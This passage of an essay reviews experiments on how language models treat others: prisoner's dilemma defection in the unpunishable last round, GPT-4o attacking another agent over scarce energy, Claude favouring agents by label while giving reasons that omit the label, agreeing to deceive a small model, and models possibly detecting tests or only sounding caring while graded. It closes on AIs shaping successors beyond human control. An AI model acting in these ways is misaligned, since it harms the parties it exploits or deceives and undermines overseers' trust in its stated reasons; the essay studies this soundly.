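The dictator game cannot show how a model behaves when the other side *loses* its power, but the prisoner's dilemma experiment in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) comes closer. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if neither does, but if only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The models knew that they would play ten rounds, so they also knew that nobody could punish them for what they did in the last one.

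| Model | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro was still cooperating more than half the time in round nine. Up to that point it might have seemed fairly kind, just as the Leiden students who wanted the most for themselves looked generous while recipients had a veto. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, so Claude cooperated more than most people do. But Claude played each version of the game only once against each opponent, and the opponents were simple programs.

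*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested models with more at stake, putting two agents in a simulated world where energy was running out and each could share with the other or attack it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, but it shared in at most 16.7% of trials. The percentages appear to come from six trials per setting, so 16.7% would be a single trial.

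More recent models also help less when they have to give up more to do it. Cassel and colleagues studied how five models treated other AI agents, not people. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 monitored conversations and could step in when one agent abused another, but this meant leaving other conversations unchecked. In the conversations where the number left unchecked affected its choice, it always stepped in if that number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. That may be good judgment, since the other conversations mattered too.

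The influence of labels is harder to defend. In a simulated purchasing job, Claude Opus 4.8 gave resources 51% of the time to a GPT-5.5 agent that researchers had labelled as Opus 4.8. It gave them only 15% of the time to another Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. It usually said that it gave resources because doing so was efficient, or refused because it needed to focus on its own task, without mentioning the label.

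Claude also showed more concern for larger AI models than for smaller ones when they were the subjects of an experiment. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When a user asked it to make a false promise to a very small model, Claude reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". We can't tell how a much larger AI would rate a human on such a scale, but this is a reason to worry about care that depends on how impressive the recipient is.

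### Why these choices are weak evidence

A model that gives away $5 in a dictator game gives up nothing, because it could not have spent the money. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that an even split may be the safe answer, or that the models have no self-interest to overcome. AIs that ran an economy, however, would have real uses for land and energy. In May 2026, most leading chatbots put charities for the world's poor first when asked where they would give money, but the money was imaginary and the answers varied with the wording of the question.

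Companies also train models to give answers that people approve of. A model that cares about people and one that has learned to sound as if it does will give the same answers while people are grading them. Models may also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Cassel and colleagues found that models said so in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but a model can be influenced by a suspicion it doesn't mention.

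AI systems that held power would also be different models from the ones in these experiments. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over a few generations, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Nobody seems to have planned either change. If generosity depends on internal settings that Zhang and colleagues could turn up or down, AIs that trained their own successors could make those successors kinder or less kind to humans, and humans without leverage could not stop them.
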